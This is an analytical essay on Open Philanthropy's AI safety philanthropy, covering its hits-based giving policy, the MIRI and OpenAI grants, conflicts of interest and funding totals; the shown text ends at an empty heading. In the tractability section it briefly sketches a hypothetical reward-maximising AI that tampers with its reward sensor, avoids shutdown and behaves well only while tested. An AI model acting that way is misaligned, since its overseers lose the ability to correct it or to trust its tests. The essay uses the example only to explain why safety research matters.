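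Karnofsky then asked which ordinary rules of good giving would have stopped a funder from backing philanthropy's greatest successes, and he replaced each of those rules with a weaker one.

| Rule he set aside | His reason | What he offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| Require strong evidence | Good evidence is expensive, so ideas that have it are seldom neglected | Judge importance, neglectedness and tractability, and consider the best and worst plausible outcomes |
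| Defer to expert opinion | Experts' favourite causes usually have funders already | Know what experts think, and worry if none of them agree |
| Justify each grant fully in writing | Staff would avoid good grants that are hard to explain | Publish the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process |
| Avoid conflicts of interest and intellectual "bubbles" at almost any cost | The people whose advice he most valued were often his friends | Disclose ties, look for the best counterarguments and consult staff who have no such ties |
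| Avoid looking overconfident and underinformed | Anyone who backs an unpopular idea will look like this to most people | Study the subject hard, admit doubts and behave honestly |

Some of the replacements were easy to satisfy. Karnofsky used "experts" to mean people with a great deal of experience of an issue, which included MIRI's own staff on AI risk, so the cause was almost certain to pass the test. A more demanding safeguard was that key staff should, where practical, understand the most important issues themselves instead of relying on friends and advisers, but Karnofsky had not managed this for his own forecast about AI.

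Karnofsky also described his ideal grant. A trusted staff member who knows a field deeply is very excited about someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange to Karnofsky at first, but when he asks about possible failures and gaps in the argument, the staff member has already thought about them. Such questioning would catch an advocate who had not done the reading. It is less useful against one who is well informed but wrong, because that person can usually answer a generalist's questions.

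### How AI did on the three criteria

In the post that made AI a priority, Open Philanthropy rated the cause's importance as extremely high, its neglectedness as high and its tractability as "reasonable". Karnofsky thought the stakes far exceeded those of the American policy causes he had considered, even after allowing for his 10 per cent forecast. He put most weight on misuse and catastrophic accidents, and less on mass unemployment because it would probably develop gradually, leave time to respond and attract other funders.

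On neglectedness, Karnofsky pointed out that only a few organisations worked on the risks, and that most of them had links to effective altruism and few staff with experience in mainstream machine learning. Musk had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grant programme but had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He conceded that several rich laboratories had shown an interest in safety and might do all the worthwhile work themselves.

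Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI could plausibly be more than 100 years away, so work on it might be futile. He became more optimistic partly because of his forecast and partly because researchers had persuaded him that they could start on some relevant problems immediately, however long the technology took. He gave the example of a system that learns by trying to maximise a reward signal. If it became capable enough, it might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then avoid being shut down so that nobody could repair it. It might also behave well in every test, because it would not discover this strategy until it knew more about the world. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy's cause report had listed the same kind of self-tampering as a way a flawed system might turn out to be harmless.

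Karnofsky's second argument for tractability was that even if particular research projects led nowhere, they would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks, though he said the field would grow best if its members did plausibly useful work. This argument makes the cause look more promising, but it also makes failure harder to notice, since nearly any grant to a researcher adds to the number of researchers. He concluded that the cause had enough potential, given its importance and neglectedness. But a grant achieves nothing, however high the stakes, if nothing anyone does now can affect the outcome, and tractability was the criterion for which he had the least evidence.

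Karnofsky committed senior staff time before large sums because he could find few "shovel-ready" opportunities, meaning grants that staff could investigate quickly. This would normally have counted against a cause, since Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff than of money. He judged AI important enough to make an exception, and promised a formal review in about a year. Spending time first was sensible because it would produce information and Open Philanthropy could still withdraw easily. However, people who have spent a year looking for grants are unlikely to conclude that there is nothing to fund. Karnofsky warned that it might be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large sums for the area, but it gave OpenAI $30 million ten months later.

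### The MIRI grant and its reviewers

Karnofsky had publicly advised against funding MIRI in 2012, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy examined its research far more thoroughly than most donors could. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months. All came from its "Agent Foundations" programme, which tries to work out mathematically how an ideally reliable reasoner would behave. Four were about how to assign sensible probabilities to statements that logic settles but that would take too much computation to check, such as whether some very distant digit of pi is a 7. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

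According to Open Philanthropy, seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Two of four advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt) also read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had worked with MIRI, so the selection of results leaned towards newer work in which he had no part. Dewey, a former research associate at MIRI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme. The staff and advisers then discussed it for a day.

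The reviewers generally found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One exception was a paper on software that checks mathematical proofs, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Together, the papers seemed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, the possibility that had made the cause urgent for Karnofsky.

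MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, their verdict was weak evidence about the research. But an institute that had made no progress could have given the same warning, so the prediction was no evidence in MIRI's favour. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to judge the work, and it gave the reviews considerable weight. It rejected an option of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and recommended $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date.

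The reasons for giving anything at all were mixed:

- Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about such topics for longest among the advisers, was also the most optimistic.
- MIRI might attract more technical people to the field and add to the variety of approaches. Some of its staff had also begun research closer to ordinary machine learning, which might turn out better.
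- MIRI had written about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and decision-makers wanted to recognise this.
- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved some compensation.

The first two are reasons to expect future benefits, while the others are mostly about rewarding what MIRI had already done. Rewarding early work can encourage others to take up neglected problems, but Open Philanthropy did not make that argument. It also had a serious worry about harm, believing that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. Although staff had reviewed the quality of the research carefully, they thought they could have defended any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled their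 attitude.

In October 2017, 13 months after MIRI's announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy (2017) attributed the increase largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. No outsider had reviewed the result in 2016 because MIRI had not yet written it up. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, since it had by then funded several other groups. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, based on its advisers' opinions.

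One enthusiastic review is weaker evidence when it follows several lukewarm ones. Suppose a good reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of being enthusiastic about a weak research programme and a 40 per cent chance of being enthusiastic about a strong one. Taken alone, an enthusiastic review is then four times as likely if the programme is strong. But exactly one enthusiastic review out of nine is about six times as likely if the programme is weak (39 per cent against 6 per cent). This calculation is somewhat unfair to MIRI because the earlier reviewers had read different papers, and the one on logical induction may have been better.

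A hits-based funder can also reply, as Open Philanthropy did, that it cares less about the average opinion than about the chance of an exceptional success, and that one distinguished enthusiast makes that chance more believable. But in 2016 Open Philanthropy had said that a renewal two years later would probably require a stronger case for the research's relevance, impressive machine learning results or some other new benefit. The review might have met the last of these conditions, but Open Philanthropy did not argue that the review had established the research's relevance. In 2019 a committee recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it still saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

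### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with the mission of building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely. It approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving it $10 million a year for three years to spend as it saw fit, with Karnofsky joining its board (Open Philanthropy, *OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment and future policy problems.

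Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It reasoned that the laboratories building the most advanced systems would largely determine whether useful safety research was possible and whether other researchers took it seriously. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly among them. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it thought, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risks. It also considered predictions beyond ten years unreliable, so it preferred being well placed to respond to events over betting on one line of research. This is a reasonable argument for getting close to a leading laboratory, since safety methods are useless if the people building AI ignore them.

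The page has less about what could go wrong. It describes an early disagreement about whether to distribute AI as widely as possible, because Open Philanthropy thought developers might have to keep some breakthroughs secret. OpenAI had since moved closer to that view. But the page does not discuss whether $30 million would speed up development of the technology Open Philanthropy feared. In his policy, Karnofsky had asked staff to consider the worst plausible outcome of a grant and to publish its major disadvantages. The page for the first MIRI grant has a section on risks and reservations, but the page for the OpenAI grant, which was 60 times as large, does not. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the grant's size.

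Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties near the end of the page. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views to decide which laboratories mattered most, and at least two of those advisers worked for one of the laboratories it selected. They may have been right, and few people knew the field better, but they had just chosen to work at OpenAI and so probably already thought it important. Their opinion was therefore not an independent reason to fund it.

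Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that asking his friends to stand aside would deprive him of the advice he valued most. This is a good reason to listen to them, but it does not explain why he should help decide on a grant to their employer. Someone without such ties could have heard the same advice and made the recommendation. Open Philanthropy consulted other laboratories and safety organisations before the grant, and Tuna still had to approve it. But one of the safeguards in Karnofsky's policy was to have staff without a personal connection assess proposals, and the page does not identify anyone who did so for this one.

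The grant drew criticism within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that $30 million was only 3 per cent of the billion dollars that OpenAI was supposed to have. He inferred that OpenAI must have wanted something other than money, and that Open Philanthropy was giving its endorsement in exchange for the board seat. He feared that a year later, someone deciding how to help with AI safety would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of grants and assume that experts on the risk approved of it. Readers answered that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that the billion dollars had been pledged but was not yet in the bank.

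The readers were probably right about the pledges. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, puts Musk's contributions to the early OpenAI at about $38 million, so Open Philanthropy's grant was not much smaller than his total. This weakens Hoffman's inference that the money hardly mattered, but strengthens the objection he made in reply to his readers that, if the sum was significant, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he believed made AI more dangerous.

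Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI already existed and would soon have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps by setting up its for-profit arm before 2019. If so, the grant may not have accelerated AI at all. But a laboratory that can easily replace a donor's money has little reason to give way when the two disagree, so the grant is also less likely to have bought much influence. This defence is most convincing if OpenAI's leaders wanted Karnofsky's advice anyway.

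### What became of the influence

Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI appeared to be reducing the risks. In 2025 its page for the grant still listed these questions without answers. Some defenders say the seat led to good changes that they cannot describe because of confidentiality agreements. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

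The public evidence about the board's power is discouraging. In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers left to start Anthropic. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a press report that the scientist who led them and others had first asked the board to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. When this failed, they left, according to three people familiar with the attempt. Karnofsky was probably still a director at the time. His relationship with the Amodeis would have been a good reason for him to stay out of the decision, even though he had joined the board to oversee OpenAI's governance.

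Karnofsky resigned from the OpenAI board in the autumn of 2021. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he cited a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother. In 2016 he had seen close ties mainly as a threat to objective judgement. At OpenAI they also led Open Philanthropy to lose the board seat that was the main purpose of a $30 million grant. The hits-based policy no longer includes his argument for tolerating conflicts of interest.

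Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board in September 2021. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her as his successor. Toner later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. If the directors did not know that the company was about to launch its most important product, they were poorly placed to supervise its safety. A year later Toner and other directors dismissed Altman, who soon returned. Hetzner (2024) reports that Toner, who resigned from the board afterwards, accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. So directors with links to the funder had formal authority over OpenAI, but their most important decision did not last.

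OpenAI also moved away from the purely non-profit structure that Open Philanthropy had joined. Musk sued over the change, and Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that he lost. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Christiano, one of the advisers from 2017, to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, though he is only a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself. He had worked on AI standards for the American government in the meantime, and there is no sign that the 2017 grant led to his appointment.

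Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview with Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal, but did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He thought it was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also stressed that the grant had given Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions. This is a fair reply to people who blame the funders for everything OpenAI has done, but in the interview he named no decision that the board seat had changed.

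Anthropic makes the balance even harder to judge. Critics can see it as another competitor in a dangerous race, while supporters can see it as a leading laboratory run by people who take the danger seriously. Neither view settles whether the grant was good, because Anthropic's founders might have started it even if Open Philanthropy had not funded OpenAI. Anthropic's success has made the conflict of interest much larger. In *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (October 2026), Pillai put 5 per cent of its shares at $48 billion, which implies a company worth about $960 billion. Karnofsky has disclosed a financial interest in both laboratories through his wife.

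### Telling good bets from bad ones

Karnofsky expected many outsiders to see a good hits-based grant as a poor decision that came from speculation, thin evidence and a self-reinforcing bubble. A bad grant would look the same to them. If 5 in 100 unconventional proposals are excellent and nearly all 100 look foolish to outsiders, a proposal that looks foolish still has only about a 5 per cent chance of being excellent. The policy can therefore stop a funder from rejecting good ideas because of how they look, but it gives no reason to approve them. Only the safeguards can provide that reason, and they must also be able to lead a funder to reject a proposal.

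Open Philanthropy applied a weaker public check to its OpenAI grant than to its much smaller MIRI grant. For MIRI, it asked outsiders to review finished papers, published their reviews anonymously and gave a third of the yearly sum it had considered. The reviews could have come out differently and they affected the decision, although staff still had great freedom over the amount. For OpenAI, it published no outside assessments and described no result that would have led it to refuse the grant.

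Karnofsky also distinguished hits-based giving from arrogance by whether funders admit uncertainty, work hard to be well informed, and avoid deception or coercion. These are good habits, and he admits uncertainty throughout his writing on AI. But a funder with all three can still fund the wrong things year after year.

Funders also find it unusually hard to learn that they are wrong. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky repeated a joke that once you become a philanthropist you never tell a bad joke again, because everybody laughs. He thought one of the worst qualities in a grantmaker was being someone people would not tell the truth to. Hoffman was harsher in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*. He worried that a movement might treat its own approval as evidence of success, like a three-year-old who covers her own behaviour chart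 in stickers and expects her parents to be proud. The MIRI reviews partly answer this worry, since most of the outside reviewers had no obvious reason to praise the work and generally did not.

A funder that expects most of its grants to fail also can't rely on results to correct its mistakes quickly, because a run of failures is consistent with what it expected. If each grant has an independent 10 per cent chance of a hit, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten in a row will fail (0.9¹⁰). An observer who began by thinking that success rates of 10 per cent and 2 per cent were equally likely should still give the higher rate a probability of 30 per cent after ten failures.

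Open Philanthropy has tried to get faster feedback by having staff make forecasts about individual grants and checking them later. Under its current policy, it also asks for clear goals and measurable progress, and rules out a project if staff are not sure what success would look like. MIRI would probably have struggled to meet that requirement with its theoretical work in 2016.

### Evidence from history and from investors

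Karnofsky's main reply to sceptics was that philanthropists had made risky bets before and changed the world. From the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation paid scientists to breed better crops for poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved about a billion people from starvation. In the 1950s Katharine McCormick funded the research behind the contraceptive pill, starting with a cheque for $40,000, when governments and other funders would not support it. His third example was the conservative legal movement in the United States, whose donors spent heavily on long-term goals without being able to predict whether they would succeed. He chose it for the size of its effect, whether or not that effect was good.

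The obvious weakness is survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that succeeded. One of Open Philanthropy's sources was a casebook of "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives" since 1900. Its compilers were looking for successes, so readers cannot learn from it how many equally bold projects failed.

This does not refute the argument that a few hits can make up for many failures. Karnofsky told Wiblin in 2018 that GiveWell's charities could prevent an infant's death for every few thousand dollars. If the figure is $4,000 and the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for only one in a thousand of the billion lives, saving those million people through GiveWell's charities would cost $4 billion. Foundations could therefore have made about 4,000 failed grants of $1 million each for every such success and still have done as well as GiveWell's donors. Nobody knows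 whether the number of comparable failures was closer to 400 or 40,000.

Survivorship bias is a much bigger problem for anyone trying to learn from these stories what a promising grant looks like. The pill was controversial, and most experts and funders had little interest in it. If most failed projects were also controversial and unpopular with experts, those features don't help predict success. To find out what distinguishes a hit, a funder has to study failures too. Open Philanthropy did some of this in its research on young fields, which covered cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology, neither of which won broad scientific acceptance, as well as more successful movements such as environmentalism. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology are more useful comparisons for AI safety than the pill because enthusiasts outside mainstream science did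 much to start all three fields.

Open Philanthropy's own record is better evidence, because it includes failures by the same people using roughly the same policy. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, lists among its hits David Baker's protein design laboratory, which it first funded in 2017 and which helped Baker win a Nobel Prize in 2024. Other hits are the movement to allow more house building in American cities and campaigns that led more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. The organisation's disappointments include malaria research that has not yet saved lives and lobbying for pandemic preparedness that failed to secure most of the proposed money. None of the hits is an AI safety grant. This does not prove that the AI grants failed, because the organisation chose the hits as illustrations. But outsiders could check within a few years whether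 the listed successes had met their goals, and Baker was already a leader in an established science.

Karnofsky's comparison with venture capital partly avoids survivorship bias. If a fund puts equal amounts into ten companies, nine go bankrupt and the tenth returns 30 times the investment, the fund triples its money. The fund's accounts include all ten companies, not just the one people talk about, so investors can see the total and refuse to back a manager who keeps choosing badly. A foundation with a billionaire donor has no comparable accounts and no investors to lose, so the success of the best venture funds is weak evidence that philanthropists can choose equally well.

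A grant can also leave the world worse off than if the donor had done nothing, whereas an investor can't lose more than the original stake. If Karnofsky's risky $1 million grant also had a 5 per cent chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected benefit would fall from 500 lives to 250. The risk of harm matters little for a theoretical institute such as MIRI, whose most likely failure is to produce nothing useful, but a great deal for OpenAI, which was trying to build the technology Open Philanthropy was worried about.

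A further difficulty with both comparisons is that success in AI safety is harder to observe. People could see the new crops in the fields, and investors can see a company's share price, but if a grant helps prevent a catastrophe, there is no event to observe. Decades from now, people in a safe world might still be unable to tell whether the grants had made it safe or the danger had always been small. They would have to judge by intermediate results, such as whether AI developers used methods that the funded researchers discovered.

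## How much money moved, from whom, and whether priorities really shifted

By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had made 107 grants for AI safety, according to *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (Grilo, 2022). Most were far less controversial than the grants to MIRI and OpenAI. Estimates of the funders' spending on AI range from $40 million to $500 million, mainly because they cover different years, donors and kinds of work.

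### Open Philanthropy's grants year by year

Open Philanthropy publishes a database with the recipient, amount, date and cause of its grants. One example from each year gives an idea of their scale.

| Year | An AI grant from that year |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute for its research competition |
| 2016 | $5.6 million over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley |
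| 2017 | $30 million over three years to OpenAI |
| 2018 | $1.1 million over five years for the first class of AI fellows |
| 2019 | $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years to MIRI |
| 2021 | $38.9 million over three years to CSET |
| 2022 | $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends |
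| 2023 | $6.9 million to Epoch, which also studies trends in AI |

The most widely used total comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. McAleese found that about $307 million of the $2.6 billion Open Philanthropy had given away was for AI safety, including $73 million in 2022. In his January 2025 revision, the AI safety total is $336 million out of $2.8 billion, or 12 per cent, including $46 million in 2023.

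The $336 million seems to stop at the end of 2023, despite the date of the revision. Grilo's trend line for the yearly totals implies an average of about $31 million a year from 2015 to 2021, or $216 million in all. Adding $73 million for 2022 and $46 million for 2023 gives $335 million.

Grilo's line rises by about $9 million a year, but it explains only 42 per cent of the variation between years. If there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least that steep about 11 per cent of the time. Much of the variation comes from multi-year grants, because the database records the whole sum in the year of the award. Counted this way, OpenAI and the first CSET grant add $30 million to 2017, nothing to 2018, $55 million to 2019 and nothing to 2020. If the recipients spent the money evenly, the figures would be $10 million, $10 million, $21 million and $11 million, and the apparent collapse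 in 2020 would become a fall of about half.

Commitments can exceed a whole field's annual spending. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, all organisations working on AI safety spent $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, and McAleese cites about $9 million for 2017. That year Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, more than three times as much. OpenAI could also spend the grant on building AI, so it is doubtful how much of it was safety funding.

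The choice of starting year can also mislead. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that money for AI governance, meaning work on policy and institutions, rose 46-fold from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But if the first CSET grant, made in 2019, is counted as governance, funding fell between 2019 and 2023.

The drop from $73 million in 2022 to $46 million in 2023 is harder to attribute to accounting, although multi-year grants probably contributed. Open Philanthropy reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered to about three-quarters of their peak. Staff were also scarce, and Ajeya Cotra wrote in September 2023 that she was the only person there who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy's total giving had grown to more than $750 million a year, so AI received about 6 per cent of it in 2023, half the long-run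 share.

### Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and FTX

Jaan Tallinn, who had long supported MIRI, gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and recommendations while Tallinn and other donors pay for the grants. In its "S-process", each panel member estimates how much good the first dollar and each further dollar would do at every applicant. A program then simulates the members taking turns to spend. The donors decide how much to trust each member and can adjust the result.

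SFF designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one person is excited about. Suppose one panel member rates a project 10 and another rates it 0, while both rate a rival 6. A committee that averaged the scores would choose the rival, but in the S-process the enthusiast can fund the first project. The S-process is a form of hits-based giving and has the same weakness, since a harmful project also needs only one enthusiast to get funding unless the donors step in.

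The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes much smaller grants, often so that one person can study or do research for a few months. McAleese put its median grant at $23,000, against $265,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI grants. The LTFF accepted 19 per cent of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54 per cent in another. For years its managers published their reasons for individual grants, which allowed outsiders to challenge those reasons. Because these reports took up too much of the managers' time, EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, later replaced them with a database that shows sooner where the money went but explains less about why. An EA Funds staff member called the old reports "excellent" but preferred managers to spend the time evaluating grants.

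The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, started the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it. The fund made grants quickly, through an open call that accepted about 4 per cent of applicants and through more than 100 outside "regrantors", who could recommend grants from their own budgets. It also announced a prize for essays that might change its views on AI. By August it had promised about $32 million for AI safety, including $5 million to Ought, a non-profit developing an AI research assistant. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the fund closed, and many recipients had to return money they had received in the previous three months.

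McAleese's figures make it possible to compare the four funders before and after the collapse.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2022 | AI safety grants in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | $46 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | none |
| SFF | $7 million | $30 million |
| LTFF | $5 million | $4 million |
| Total | $117 million | $80 million |

Total funding fell by almost a third in the year after ChatGPT came out, even though Tallinn's fund gave about four times as much as before. The 2022 figure is probably too high, since some of the money FTX promised never arrived and some went back to its creditors.

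Adding the rows together also counts some dollars twice. About 40 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so a dollar could appear once as a grant to the fund and again as a grant to a researcher. McAleese removed these transfers from his chart. The US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme for AI safety research poses the same problem, because Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it.

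The funders shared people as well as money. Beckstead moved to FTX, and Asya Bergal, an Open Philanthropy employee, chaired the LTFF until 2023, when Open Philanthropy and the LTFF began to separate. An applicant rejected by one funder could still try another, but a grantee supported by three funders had not necessarily convinced three independent judges.

By 2023, philanthropists were no longer the only source of money for AI safety. McAleese estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, were together spending about $32 million a year on it, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He guessed the size of each safety team, multiplied it by typical pay and doubled the result to cover other costs. His estimates for universities, excluding work the EA funders paid for, ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on what counts as safety research.

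### How the totals reach half a billion dollars

The lowest widely quoted figure covers only 2019. In *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI risk that year, a tenth of the $416 million they gave to all causes. It warned that its numbers were extremely rough. The estimate can't be a simple sum of the awards made in 2019, since the first CSET grant alone was $55 million that year.

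Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, gave the highest figure in her December 2023 article, *Effective Altruism Funded the "AI Existential Risk" Ecosystem with Half a Billion Dollars*. She included several donors besides Open Philanthropy, and an "ecosystem" covers more than research grants.

| Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million (80,000 Hours) | 2019 | Estimated EA spending on AI risk in one year |
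| $307 million (McAleese) | To mid-2023 | Open Philanthropy's AI grants |
| $336 million (McAleese's revision) | Apparently to the end of 2023 | Open Philanthropy's AI grants |
| $500 million (Weiss-Blatt) | To December 2023 | Several donors' money for a network of organisations |

Her figure of "half a billion" fairly describes what the main donors had given by the end of 2023, but not Open Philanthropy's AI grants alone. Open Philanthropy's $336 million, SFF's $53 million, the Future Fund's $32 million and the LTFF's $10 million come to $431 million. Musk's $10 million, two gifts to MIRI worth about $20 million and a $25 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute bring the total to about $486 million, before removing overlaps. Open Philanthropy's own total passed $450 million only later, according to its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.

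McAleese's chart leaves out another cryptocurrency gift, worth $665 million on paper, that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. Including it is also defensible and would more than double the total, although the institute had given away only a small part of the gift by 2023.

The biggest judgement is whether to count money for the effective altruist movement itself. Open Philanthropy's database lists about $72 million in 2022 for "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", almost exactly as much as it lists for AI risk that year. The grants included $8.9 million for a shared office near Harvard, $4.5 million for the organisation that runs LessWrong and $3 million for marketing 80,000 Hours. Some of this money went towards recruiting people into AI safety, and some towards recruiting them into work on pandemics or other causes. There is good reason to include part of it when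 estimating how much money helped to spread concern about AI, but it should be left out of estimates of how much the funders spent on research.

Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022) can mislead readers about how much each funder gave to AI. In 2022 one reader concluded from it that FTX had given ten times as much to AI that year as Open Philanthropy had, $20 million against $1.8 million. Maule replied that the downloadable file gives each grant only one label, so a single AI grant of more than $13 million appeared there only as "Longtermism". Including the missing grants puts Open Philanthropy well ahead of FTX.

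### Worldview diversification

Global health received far more money than AI throughout the period. Maule found $2.6 billion in grants by effective altruist organisations from 2012 to the summer of 2022, about 63 per cent of it for global health. That share would be lower if he had included some of Open Philanthropy's other causes, such as criminal justice reform. In 80,000 Hours' estimate for 2019, global health got 44 per cent, farm animals 13 per cent, and AI and biosecurity about 10 per cent each. The funders could call AI a leading priority and still spend this way because of "worldview diversification", a policy that Karnofsky published in December 2016.

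He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. For example, someone might believe that animals' suffering matters nearly as much as people's, or that most of the people a donor can help have not been born yet. Open Philanthropy would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

Diversifying across worldviews differs from maximising expected value. Suppose a funder gives a 20 per cent probability to a worldview in which a dollar for AI safety does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar for bed nets, and 80 per cent to one in which it does no good. In expectation, the AI dollar does 200 times as much good, so a strict maximiser would stop buying bed nets, while a funder that diversifies would fund both.

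Karnofsky had several reasons for spreading the money. He thought the first grants in a neglected area usually do more good than later ones, and that working in many areas would teach his staff more and keep their options open. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, he also worried that whenever unconventional work looked extremely cost-effective to him, he might be misguided in some fundamental way. He was happy to make big bets on such work but "would be uncomfortable if that were all we were doing". He did not think putting a probability on this worry would deal with it.

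The same essay contains a calculation that he declined to follow to its conclusion. He imagined four developments that might each reveal a use for billions of dollars five times as good as GiveWell's top charities. One of them was a large supply of promising grants in an outstanding cause such as AI safety. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent.

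Money saved for later would then do at least 1.7 times (0.34 × 5) as much good in expectation as money given to those charities immediately, even if it achieved nothing in the other 66 per cent of cases. Taken literally, this was a reason to cut the charities' funding to a minimum. But his view had already changed within a year, and switching between minimum and maximum funding could shift more than $100 million a year. He preferred to change course slowly so that charities and other donors could plan.

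AI's share was also small because there was little to fund, though Karnofsky could imagine finding billions of dollars' worth of grants if transformative AI looked clearly imminent. AI did not yet have to compete with bed nets for money, because Open Philanthropy was well below its ceiling of 5 per cent of available capital a year. This was so even as the grants it investigated rose from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016.

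In January 2018, Karnofsky's *Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy* described how Moskovitz and Tuna's whole fortune might eventually be divided. He expected longtermist causes, including AI and biosecurity, to get the largest share, at least half of all available capital. "Straightforward charity", such as GiveWell's recommendations, would probably get about 10 per cent. Because the money would be spent over decades, these shares were compatible with yearly grants that favoured global health, but Karnofsky already intended a far bigger change than the grants had yet produced.

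Funders faced a real trade-off between catastrophic risks and global health in 2023, when Open Philanthropy revised its priorities and announced that it would expand its work on catastrophic risks. GiveWell's median forecast was that its funding from Open Philanthropy would fall from $251 million in 2023 to $71 million in 2025. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found that funding for AI had grown over the previous five years while funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed roughly level, so the growth in AI funding had not come at the expense of work on pandemics. Global health still attracted very large sums, and the biggest grant of 2024 was for clean drinking water, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025).

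Diversification protected the other causes from one speculative argument, but it didn't determine how much each cause should get. Giving half to longtermism was a judgement, and a third or two-thirds would also have fitted the policy. People who trust the calculations more than Karnofsky did can argue that any of the causes deserves a larger share. In a comment on Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, Grilo estimated that corporate campaigns for chicken welfare were 680 times as cost-effective as its threshold for a grant, and asked the funder to be more open about how it divided money between animals and people.

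### Change of mind or original purpose

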